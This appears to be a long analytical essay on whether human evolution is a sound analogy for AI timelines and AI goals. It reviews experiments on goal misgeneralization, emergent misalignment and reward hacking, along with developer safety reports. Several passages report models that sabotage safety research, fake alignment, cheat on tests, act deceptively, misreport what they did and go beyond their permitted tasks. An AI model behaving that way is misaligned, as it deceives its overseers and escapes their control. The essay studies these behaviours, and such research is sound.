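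How much testing can help depends on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to defeat humanity, and that those methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do it. Barnett and colleagues saw no reason to expect a sharp line between the two. They noted that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through similar intermediate stages. Developers have already made language models much more controllable by releasing them and fixing the problems that appeared.

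S.K. replied with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its systems gradually, but researchers miss an intermediate model's misalignment because they can't read its reasoning. The scenario is fiction, so it shows only that gradual progress doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Yudkowsky's doubt about staged opportunities to take power also applies, since a clever enough system might recognize that they are staged. Barnett and colleagues can answer that a system with a little power can reveal a good deal about how it would use more. But that evidence is unreliable if the system expects to gain by waiting, a possibility breeders have never had to allow for.

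## What do trained AI systems show about goals without the analogy?

When Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019, nobody knew whether trained systems would come to pursue goals of their own, so people argued by analogy to whichever living thing seemed most similar to a network in training. Since then, researchers have trained networks, changed their environments and recorded what they pursued. These results come from networks trained by gradient descent, so they don't depend on what gradient descent resembles.

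### The agent that ignored the coin

The first experiments used video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dealt with the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

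They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what earned the reward. It is a failure of inner alignment, since the reward was exactly what the researchers intended. A failure of outer alignment corresponds to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification. The report's example is feedback that made some AI systems better at convincing human evaluators they were correct, but no better at being correct.

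The researchers also let the agent pass through the end wall, to test whether its goal was to move right or to reach the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there. In the same training run, the part of the system that estimates future reward had learned a different proxy for the coin. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

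In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This is much like the human taste for sugar, and Langosco and colleagues themselves made the comparison with evolution, but their results don't depend on it.

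The CoinRun result has two complications. First, an agent can run into a coin by accident on its way to the right. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and the difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Second, the agent may not have had a wrong goal in the sense that people have goals. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Unlike people who use contraception, who know what children are, this agent may never have learned to tell a coin from the background. Langosco and colleagues also said their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

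The fault was easy to correct once someone knew its cause. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. A maze agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner was harder to correct, and kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. These experiments show that training can give an agent an unintended goal and that developers can correct it if they know what to vary. We can't use them to estimate how often unintended goals arise, because the researchers built the levels so that a proxy would work.

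### Are the resulting goals predictable?

Brown and Young (2026) tested whether an agent's training history predicts its goals in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 agents to find one object each in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of these agents, each on another object, which gave 96 more agents. They put every agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

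They tested whether each agent's choices were consistent by giving every object a score. If objects A and B have scores a and b, the agent should choose A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

A score 2 points higher than option B's corresponds to choosing option A about 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the 276 pairs predicted the favourite in about 90% of the rest, where guessing would get half. If an agent chose erratically, no set of 24 scores could reproduce its preferences over all the pairs.

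After training on the second object, agents still valued features of the first, even when those features were not part of the second goal. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and the new feature less, so reversing the order of training could change the result significantly. Brown and Young then built a simple model that predicted an agent's choices from its training history, with good accuracy even for types of history they had not used to fit it.

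This is evidence against the claim that nobody can predict which goals training will produce, but only for small networks in mazes. The rules may not carry over even to other mazes. Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape, whereas an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The persistence of early goals resembles Yudkowsky's account of human drives, which formed before people could plan and survived afterwards. This persistence is less alarming in AI training than in evolution, because developers choose what to train first and a good goal should persist as well as a bad one.

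### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models, unlike a maze agent, can often understand what their developers want, so experiments on them are closer to the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case code with security flaws. When asked about unrelated things, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although none of the examples expressed such a wish. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

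*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the earlier study also fine-tuned models on secure code and on insecure code with an educational purpose. Neither had this effect, so training on flawed code was not enough to cause it. One explanation is that the model learned from the intention the examples implied.

The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

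Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the same effect. They then tried 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, and counted a model as misaligned only if training on insecure code made its answers significantly worse than training on secure code. Only two of the 12 met this standard in both of their training runs. Misalignment also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught. A version of the model counted as safe if its answers were not significantly worse, so the tests could have missed small effects.

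Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models on 13 training sets, with about 3,200 test questions on eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out questions on the subject of the training, so that a model trained to give bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, the shift is

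(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

which is the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that the training used up. A model that went from 50% to 71% would have a shift of 0.42.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
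| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The same models showed almost no shift after training on the same prompts with good answers. The two newest models, in the bottom rows, had the smallest shifts, but this may not mean that developers have learned to prevent the problem. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged. Gemma-4-31B had a small average shift but became much more deceptive. Each figure comes from one training run per training set, and other language models graded the answers.

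The insecure-code data produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions in any of the eight models, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that such data affects few open models. Other data have stronger effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of replies were misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after finance data and 27.3% after sports data.

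This is good evidence that narrow training can have broad effects nobody intended, but poor evidence that training usually has such effects, since the researchers chose data with something wrong in it and still got very different results from one model to the next. The evidence on whether the misalignment can be corrected is mixed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo it almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of answer length. With lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which none of four mixtures of pretraining data prevented the misalignment.

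### Learning to cheat

Developers do not normally train models on data they know to be harmful, but they do reward models for passing tests. Models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test rather than doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what happens when models learn to do this. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), Anthropic's researchers trained models on coding tasks that were open to such exploits and told the models about the exploits. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned.

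Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that the models had to cheat to pass. Across five runs, misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but it did not rise in models that never learned to. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) ran a similar replication at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and found low rates of misalignment on all but one of their tests.

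Anthropic also found a correction, called inoculation prompting, which describes the cheating as acceptable during training. Jose and Stastny told models that passing the tests was their only goal and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to. The broad misalignment therefore seems to come from what cheating implies about the kind of system that does it. Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from such prompts, but accepted in reply to a reader that their low rates and wide error bars made it hard to draw conclusions.

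Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same idea before the training began. They trained it on about 56,000 documents they had written, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. When asked, the model approved of reward hacking, and it kept to this view in debates. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs while the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A developer who had relied on the model's stated opinions would have expected the opposite. This limits what developers can conclude from asking a system about its goals, which was also Soares's complaint about language models' good answers to moral questions.

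### What developers report about their own models

The strongest evidence that developers can find and correct such faults comes from Anthropic, which reported in August 2026 that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found fixes for all ten alignment failures it was asked to work on, without making the models less capable. The failures included deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The best fixes also improved results on tests Claude had not worked with and on models more than four times as large.

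On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of what Anthropic calls the safety headroom, the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the automated researchers would raise it to 94 and the human researchers to 68. This is direct evidence that people can correct known faults, and the larger models and unseen tests make it stronger. It does not show how many faults developers have yet to notice, since someone had to choose the ten faults.

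Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 likewise describes no new concerning alignment properties, and rates the alignment risk of the company's more capable Claude Fable 5 as very low. If the rating is right, ordinary commercial training does not usually produce dangerous goals at the present level of ability. But both favourable results come from the company that sells the models. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of severe misalignment in some of its systems, and that it could not identify a single root cause.

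OpenAI reported a less favourable result at about the same time. In September 2026 it decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in OpenAI's own testing than the previous one had. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. This finding is more credible than a company's good news about itself because OpenAI gave up a product as a result.

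Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become more capable and less likely to stop before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep a system within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Perhaps training that rewarded persistence also taught the model to overlook limits, as the agent with the chests learned to overvalue keys, but OpenAI is still investigating the cause. The case supports the claim that training can instil unintended tendencies and shows that tests can find them before release, but it does not yet show that they can be corrected.

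### What the analogy still adds

Direct evidence from trained AI systems has largely replaced human evolution as a reason to think that training can produce the wrong goals, and as a guide to how often this happens and which goals result. An agent trained to collect a coin has ignored it, so the history of contraception is no longer needed to show that training can go wrong in this way.

The more direct observations of AI systems there are, the less the human case can change an estimate of how often training fails. Counted alone as a full observation, the human case raised the average estimate from 50% to 67%. Someone with the same starting assumption who first counts Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models as 12 observations, two of them failures, gets an estimate of 3/14, or 21%. Adding the human case then raises it only to 4/15, or 27%. Neither figure is a forecast, because the 12 models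 belong to just four families and the researchers chose the flawed training data.

These experiments cannot replace the analogy as support for the claim that wrong goals appear late, because they all concern systems that already exist. Soares expects good behaviour to fail when a system's abilities leap, so he would expect weaker systems to behave well before then. Bad behaviour in weaker systems counts somewhat against the view that misalignment will stay hidden until late, and it gives developers examples to practise on. However, these examples may differ from the faults of a system that understands it is being tested.

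The closest available evidence is how misalignment changes as models become larger and more capable, and it is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found a positive correlation between size and misalignment (0.67), but consistent effects only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship, but their largest model had 70 billion weights. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's rating of that model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable systems. But Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive Claude models, and suggested that better training was the reason.

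Extending these trends to much more capable systems assumes that nothing changes abruptly along the way. The human example is a reason to doubt this, since human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' but humans can do things no chimpanzee can. For the same reason, showing that a fix works on a model four times as large is not the kind of test Soares has in mind, unless the larger model is also far more capable. How much the human example adds to the direct evidence therefore depends on how likely such a leap in ability is, and on whether goals would go wrong when it happened.

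## If the analogy is doubted, do both conclusions weaken?

Measurements of AI progress and experiments on trained networks now provide much of the evidence that people used to take from evolution. Evolution still plays some part in arguments about when AI will arrive and whether its goals will be wrong, but the two arguments depend on it in different ways. Some differences between natural selection and AI development weaken only one of the two conclusions, and one of the most popular objections makes short timelines more likely and misalignment less likely. Critics often overlook this and reject the analogy as a whole.

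### A bound and a model

Suppose a hiker without a map crosses a mountain range in thirty days. A hiker with a map can probably cross it in thirty days or fewer, even if the two have very little in common. The second hiker may take a different route or ride a horse, and any difference that helps makes thirty days a safer limit. But you can predict where the second hiker will camp only if the two travel in much the same way.

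The usual argument about timelines resembles the estimate of thirty days. If E is the computation evolution used and N is the computation engineers will need, the claim is only that

N ≤ E.

This is a bound, and it holds if engineers do no worse than evolution did, even if they work in a completely different way. It fails if they need more than E. Evolution may have been lucky, so that a second attempt with the same resources would probably fail. E may also leave out something that engineers have to supply, such as a world for the animals to live in.

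The misalignment argument treats human evolution as similar enough to AI training to show what training will produce. It requires training to instil goals the way selection did, by favouring good results without directly controlling what the system wants. Developers can choose what to reward, so the human case may make the danger look greater than it is. But it may also make the danger look smaller, because an AI system may be able to recognise a test, whereas no early human knew about natural selection or could fake the traits it favoured.

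Each conclusion also has a modest version that needs little similarity and an ambitious version that needs a lot.

| | Needs little similarity | Needs close similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | AI will need at most about as much computation as evolution used | AI will need about as much computation as evolution used |
| Goals | A search that selects by results can produce a mind with other goals | Training will probably give AI the wrong goals |

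Cotra put 10% of her weight on the ambitious version about timelines, while Karnofsky relied on the modest one.

For goals, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts only the modest version of the analogy, and *Against most AI risk analogies* makes the same distinction. That essay objects to Cotra's comparison of AI to a chimpanzee. It argues that the chimpanzee illustrates well that misalignment is logically possible, but that there is no strong reason to prefer it to a golden retriever as a guide to how plausible misalignment is. It also accepts human evolution as a way to convey that inner misalignment is logically possible.

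The modest versions of the two conclusions aren't equally useful. If the upper bound on computation holds, AI is achievable with a certain amount of computation, and people can plan around that. The possibility that a search will produce unintended goals is only a reason to check whether it has. People who want to forecast AI's goals therefore have to defend a closer resemblance between evolution and AI development than people who want a limit on the computation required.

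### Objections that affect one conclusion

The table lists the main objections to the analogy and what each would do to the two conclusions if it were correct.

| Objection | Short timelines | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence may have taken extraordinary luck | Weaker, since 10^41 FLOP may be far too little | Almost no effect |
| Rerunning evolution would also take a simulated world | Weaker, for the same reason | No effect |
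| People pursue fitness well enough | No effect | Weaker |
| Human abilities leapt because of culture, which AI cannot gain a second time | Little effect on the date, but a sudden leap is less likely | Weaker, mainly the claim that goals will fail suddenly |
| Engineers far outdo blind search | Stronger | Weaker |
| One person's learning is a better comparison than evolution | 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP replaces 10^41 | Different evidence, and people disagree about what it shows |
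| AI training does not produce general minds as evolution did | Weaker | Weaker |

Luck in human evolution has almost no effect on the misalignment argument, because people would like sugar and use contraception however improbable their evolution was. But it indirectly affects one reply to that argument. Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* cites the enormous human population as evidence that evolution's method of giving people goals worked. Most observers will belong to a populous species even if most intelligent species dwindle, so the size of our population is weaker evidence than it seems.

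Suppose 100 planets have intelligent life. On 10 of them the species grows to 10 billion, and on the other 90 it loses interest in having children and settles at 10 million. About 99% of all individuals then live on the 10 successful planets. The self-sampling assumption recommends reasoning as if you were a random member of the whole group, and anyone who does so should expect to belong to a thriving species, even though nine species in ten failed. The size of the human population is therefore weaker evidence for Cannell's view than it seems, and the absence of ruins from other species, which he also cited, matters more to his case.

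The computation needed to simulate an environment affects only the bound, because it doesn't change what humans want. Cotra, quoted in the discussion of Sempere's essay *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, thought that the evolution anchor was likely to be enough computation for a transformative model, "although I am not confident", and that the model would probably need more computation than its environment. If the two needed equal amounts, the total would double, and falling prices alone would make a run of that size affordable about two and a half years later. The bound is seriously weakened only if the environment needs many times more computation than the brains.

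The dispute about fitness affects the misalignment argument instead. If a survey found that most people secretly wanted as many descendants as possible, that argument would lose its main example, but Cotra's total would not change, because it depends on how many nervous systems there were and how many seconds they ran.

The objection about culture counts against Soares's combination of a sudden leap and a failure of alignment, but it has little bearing on when AI will arrive. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope explained the human leap by people's ability to pass on what they learned. If he is right, AI might still arrive next year, but developers would probably see it coming and could correct bad goals along the way.

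### Engineers who outdo evolution

The most common complaint about the evolution analogy is that evolution is very inefficient. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding its waste would save 5 orders of magnitude of compute or 25. Each order of magnitude saved would make an evolutionary search feasible about a year sooner if effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, or about eight years sooner if only the price of computing falls.

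Byrnes used a similar idea to defend his expectation that a fairly simple learning algorithm will be enough for AGI. A critic might ask why evolution then took billions of years to produce a technological civilization. He replies in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that the algorithm also needs the right rewards, a large enough brain and a suitable environment, which for humans includes a culture full of ideas. Early humans had no reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, or to listen when nobody was sharing. AI developers don't have to wait for a culture to develop, because one already exists.

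A critic who stresses how much better engineers are than evolution usually means to reassure people about AI's goals. But the same claim makes AI likely to arrive sooner. Let D be the claim that engineers far outdo blind search. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that short timelines are 70% likely if D is true and 40% likely if it is false, and that misalignment is 25% likely if D is true and 45% likely if it is false. Someone who gives D a probability of 0.3 should then give short timelines a probability of

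0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49.

The same calculation gives a probability of misalignment of 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.39. If this person comes to think more highly of engineers and raises D to 0.6, one conclusion becomes more likely and the other less likely.

| | D at 30% | D at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 49% | 58% |
| Misalignment | 39% | 33% |
| Both | 18% | 18% |

The last row assumes that D is the only connection between the two conclusions. On these numbers, the critic's argument makes AI look safer in the long run but hardly changes the chance of getting misaligned AI soon, which is the outcome that leaves least time to prepare.

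The result depends heavily on the 25%. It assumes that people who outdo evolution at producing intelligence also outdo it at producing the goals they want, but not all the reasons for thinking engineers are better support this. The speed of gradient descent doesn't help with wrong goals that never show up in training. Copying a good idea from the brain saves developers from searching for it but doesn't help them decide what to reward. Foresight, testing and retraining help more, because developers can use them on goals as well as abilities. Training on human text also helps with both, up to a point.

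Suppose engineers are far better than evolution at producing abilities but no better at instilling goals. Misalignment would then be 45% likely whether or not D is true. Raising the probability of D from 30% to 60% would leave that figure unchanged but raise the chance of both outcomes from 22% to 26%, so greater confidence in engineers would make the situation look worse.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, centers on this question. One speaker predicts that history will repeat itself, and the measure developers use to train the first AGI will bear no resemblance to the goals of the resulting superintelligence. The other, Simplicia, accuses him of an almost ideological refusal to accept that people can train a system to do something and get a system that does it. She thinks experience plainly contradicts him, since people train networks for very specific tasks all the time.

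Simplicia is right that "no resemblance" goes beyond the human evidence, since the things people want still resemble what used to help their ancestors reproduce. Her own evidence is stronger on abilities than on goals. The agent that learned to play CoinRun also did what its developers trained it to do, but only while the coin stayed at the end of the level. A network that performs its task well supports the claim that engineers can produce abilities on demand, but it supports the claim about goals only if it keeps doing what they intended when conditions change.

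### A person's lifetime as the comparison

Byrnes and Pope prefer to compare training with what a brain learns after birth. For timelines, this replaces the evolution anchor with the lifetime anchor, which is at least 13 orders of magnitude smaller.

The effect on a forecast is smaller than that gap suggests. The simplified version of Cotra's forecast treats each anchor as a single value. In that version, moving evolution's 10% weight to the lifetime anchor raises the chance that 10^28 FLOP is enough from 5% to 15%, but leaves the median at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The largest training runs have also probably passed the lifetime anchor already without producing transformative AI.

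Byrnes's answer, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, would be that those runs used the wrong algorithm. He worked out what follows from several assumptions that he did not fully believe: human intelligence comes from a particular learning algorithm, the algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks, people can understand it but do not yet, and someone will eventually work it out and build transformative AI with it.

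On these assumptions, Byrnes disputed Cotra's decision to multiply the computation of a human lifetime by about 1,000. One of her reasons was that things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Byrnes thought this counted the inefficiency twice, because the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already describes what a computer would need to simulate a brain. He used energy as an example. A computer that fast might draw 200 kilowatts, about 10,000 times as much as the brain's 20 watts, and nobody would multiply that by another 1,000, to 200 megawatts, because machines are generally inefficient.

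He expected the right multiplier to be well below 1, at least after a few years of work on the algorithm, because a programmer who understands what a group of neurons does doesn't have to simulate each one. For example, if a circuit of 30 neurons only sends a wave of activity round and round, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace it.

Byrnes also estimated that a training run ten times as large as AlphaStar's, which took 14 days for 10^23 FLOP, would take 140 days at the same speed, if brain-like algorithms were as easy to spread over many chips. He thought one or two full runs might be enough, after many smaller experiments. He concluded that once researchers understood the algorithm, it was plausible (more than about 25% likely) that they would be less than ten years from industrial systems able to train transformative AI, and that a run would cost less than $10 million.

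In this scenario, the supply of computing hardly matters, and the date depends on when someone discovers the algorithm. The lifetime anchor therefore supports short timelines only for people who expect that discovery soon. Evolution's computation also becomes relevant again, because natural selection used it to find the learning algorithm that the lifetime anchor assumes is already known. Engineers can avoid repeating that computation only if they can find the algorithm by thinking, experimenting or studying brains.

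*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope's 2022 essay, argues for this comparison only to explain how values arise, not to estimate how much computation AI needs. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that evolution shapes only the genome, so its counterpart would be a developer who chose a network's architecture and training settings and hoped the right goals would follow. It would be reasonable to expect that developer to fail, but nobody is trying to build AI that way.

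Pope found human learning reassuring, but Byrnes uses the same comparison and is worried. Byrnes expected developers to imitate the brain's learning algorithm and largely ignore the circuits that supply its rewards. They would write a reward function instead, starting with whatever was easy and obvious, and adjust it by trial and error. Children learn to be kind partly because they are born ready to care about other people's affection and approval. An AI system that learned in the same way would lack this readiness unless someone built it in. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes still regards the design of reward functions as central to a technical problem that he thinks recent progress in AI has not solved.

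Some defenders of the original analogy accept this comparison and point out that what people value differs both from what would bring them the most reward and from what would maximize their fitness. An AI system's values might likewise differ from what scores best in training and from what its makers intended. Critics reply that an AI system's values should differ much less from its makers' intentions than human values do from fitness, because developers can specify what they want in detail and give constant feedback, whereas fitness depends on a few events over a whole life. Defenders answer that developers also care about distant consequences, such as whether a system will be safe years from now, and get hardly any feedback on those.

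### Doubting that training produces general minds

Both conclusions weaken if training a neural network is not a way to produce a general mind. If gradient descent will produce general intelligence much as natural selection did, short timelines are more likely, because developers already know how to run larger training runs. Misalignment is also more likely, because the resulting mind would come from a process that selects by results.

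Byrnes rejected A, and some of his readers disagreed. He had said that people invented every well-known learning algorithm. One reader pointed to an experiment by Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. Byrnes replied that the search supplied one short formula to a program with probably thousands of lines of human-written code, and that the researchers had deliberately included the known method among the possibilities. Another reader thought Byrnes's examples from flight and robotics were a poor guide, because machine learning already depends on enormous automated searches and those fields never did.

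The second reader still treated the limited progress of such searches as modest evidence against A. The reader still thought AGI could be produced this way, but raised the estimate of the compute needed from about 10^28 operations to about 10^33. Effective compute would take about five more years to grow by that factor if it grew 10.7-fold a year, or about nine if it grew 3.6-fold.

Another invented example shows how much a shared premise can matter. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.6. Short timelines are 60% likely if A is true and 40% likely if it is false, and misalignment is 50% likely if A is true and 20% likely if it is false. The overall probability of short timelines is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and that of misalignment is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. The person then hears a good objection and halves the probability of A to 0.3.

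| | A at 60% | A at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 52% | 46% |
| Misalignment | 38% | 29% |
| Both | 21% | 15% |

Both conclusions weaken, but neither collapses, since AI might arrive soon by another route and might have the wrong goals for another reason.

The example also shows how strongly a shared premise ties the two conclusions together. Their covariance is the chance that both are true minus the chance that both would be true if they were unrelated. If A is the only connection, the covariance is

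P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.0144,

where 0.2 and 0.3 are the amounts by which A raises the probability of short timelines and of misalignment. Dividing by the standard deviations of the two outcomes, about 0.50 and 0.49, gives a correlation of about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they always go together. Someone who learned for certain that timelines were short would raise the probability of misalignment only from 38% to 41%.

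For the two conclusions to be strongly correlated, A would have to affect the probability of each far more. If it raised each from 10% to 90%, the correlation would be about 0.63. Few people rely that heavily on one premise, and there is plenty of evidence on both questions that has nothing to do with A.

D has the opposite effect. At a probability of 30%, it contributes a covariance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.0126. If A and D are independent and their effects add, the total is 0.0144 − 0.0126 = 0.0018, or nearly zero. On these numbers, someone who partly accepted both premises would have almost no reason to expect the timing of AI's arrival to be correlated with whether its goals are wrong.

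The 20% chance of misalignment without A is open to question, because it rests on the assumption that the alternatives to training a general mind by brute search are safer. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes had no idea whether the route he expected would make safe AGI easier to build than an automated search.

If the two routes are equally dangerous, misalignment might be 50% likely whether or not the evolution analogy holds, and doubting the analogy would not change that probability. People who reject the analogy have therefore rejected only one account of how misalignment would happen. To argue against the prediction itself, they still have to show that the route they expect is safer.

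Doubting A also weakens some of the reassuring evidence. Experiments in which developers corrected a network's goals used gradient descent, so they are a weaker guide to AI that works in another way. According to a reader's summary of *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope's reply to an interview), Yudkowsky doubts that current methods will reach AGI. He thinks investment may lead to a method that does, in which case alignment techniques designed for current methods would not help. Pope, by the same account, is more optimistic that current methods can reach AGI, and notes that alignment techniques have usually carried over when those methods improved. Pope therefore accepts more of A than Yudkowsky does but expects a better outcome, which does not fit the pattern the example assumes.

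### Is it inconsistent to use evolution both ways?

A critic could accuse people who believe both conclusions of choosing whichever view of evolution suits them. In the timelines argument they treat evolution as a crude process that engineers should easily beat, but in the goals argument they treat it as very similar to what engineers do. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a related complaint about the goals argument alone. It accuses people who use that argument of wanting to "have it both ways" by treating evolution as an accurate guide to AI training, but as only a striking metaphor where the comparison is inaccurate.

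The charge fails against someone who uses evolution only as an upper bound on timelines. An upper bound allows engineers to be more efficient than evolution, and using evolution as a model of AI goals only requires goals to arise in a similar way in both. Engineers could be a trillion times more efficient and still select by results, as evolution did.

The charge is stronger when someone uses a particular advantage of engineers as a reason to expect AI soon, then ignores it when discussing goals. For example, a person who expects AI soon because developers can run thousands of experiments and learn from each one should also expect them to learn something about their systems' goals. That person could answer that some faults don't appear in experiments, but this needs its own argument, which human evolution doesn't provide.

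Yudkowsky is a good test because he treats the two uses of evolution very differently. He rejected Cotra's method and expected AI earlier than she did. According to Astral Codex Ten, he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. He thought evolution was a poor guide to how much computation AI would need, yet he uses human evolution as his main example of how goals go wrong.

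Yudkowsky can consistently expect engineers' advantages to show up in abilities first, because he holds that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals. But his account of timelines is in tension with the analogy. In that account, AGI requires less computation as people learn more about how to build minds. The more they understand the minds they are building, the less their work resembles natural selection, which involves no understanding. In 2007, Yudkowsky wrote that a human engineer who had invented a reasoning creature would have replaced its old drives.

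How serious the tension is depends on what kind of knowledge reduces the computation AI needs. If researchers learn how intelligence works and design systems accordingly, they will probably be better able to choose the systems' goals. If they only learn how to train networks more efficiently, they can get the same abilities from less computation without understanding what happens inside. Most of the recent gains in algorithmic efficiency seem to be of this second kind, since nobody can yet explain in detail how a leading model works. That makes it easier for Yudkowsky to hold both beliefs, although he doubted that the methods that produced these gains would reach AGI.

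*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on what natural selection can show about advanced AI, argues that evolution left the human brain with severe limits on its computing power, speed and memory, so it would be foolish to suppose that nothing could surpass it. Its worry about a superior intelligence depends on the machine also having a human-like desire for domination and resources. The brain's limits are no evidence of such a desire, since a machine with no desires could exceed them just as well. The misalignment argument predicts goals that went along with success in training, and these need not be human-like, because developers do not train AI systems by making them compete for mates and food.

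The same facts about evolution would bear directly on both conclusions in one case, where developers built AI with the evolutionary programs that Shulman and Bostrom considered. The computation evolution used would then be a fair guide to the computation needed, apart from luck and the efficiencies developers could find, and the human example would be a much closer model for the AI's goals. Almost nobody expects AI to arrive like this. Karnofsky used the computation for such a run only as an upper limit, and he expected developers to find a better method. Anyone who uses the limit this way can't assume that the lesson about goals also applies, because the better method might instil goals quite differently. They have to say which method they expect and why goals would go wrong under it as they did under evolution.

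## Do people hold both beliefs because of evolution?

Many people expect AI to match humans soon and also expect it to have goals its makers did not intend. The two conclusions depend on evolution in different ways, so a person can accept one use of it and reject the other. If people did reach both beliefs from evolution, they should cite it for each. They should also find both less likely if they come to believe that training does not produce general minds as natural selection did. And when researchers ask people why they hold either belief, evolution should come up in the answers.

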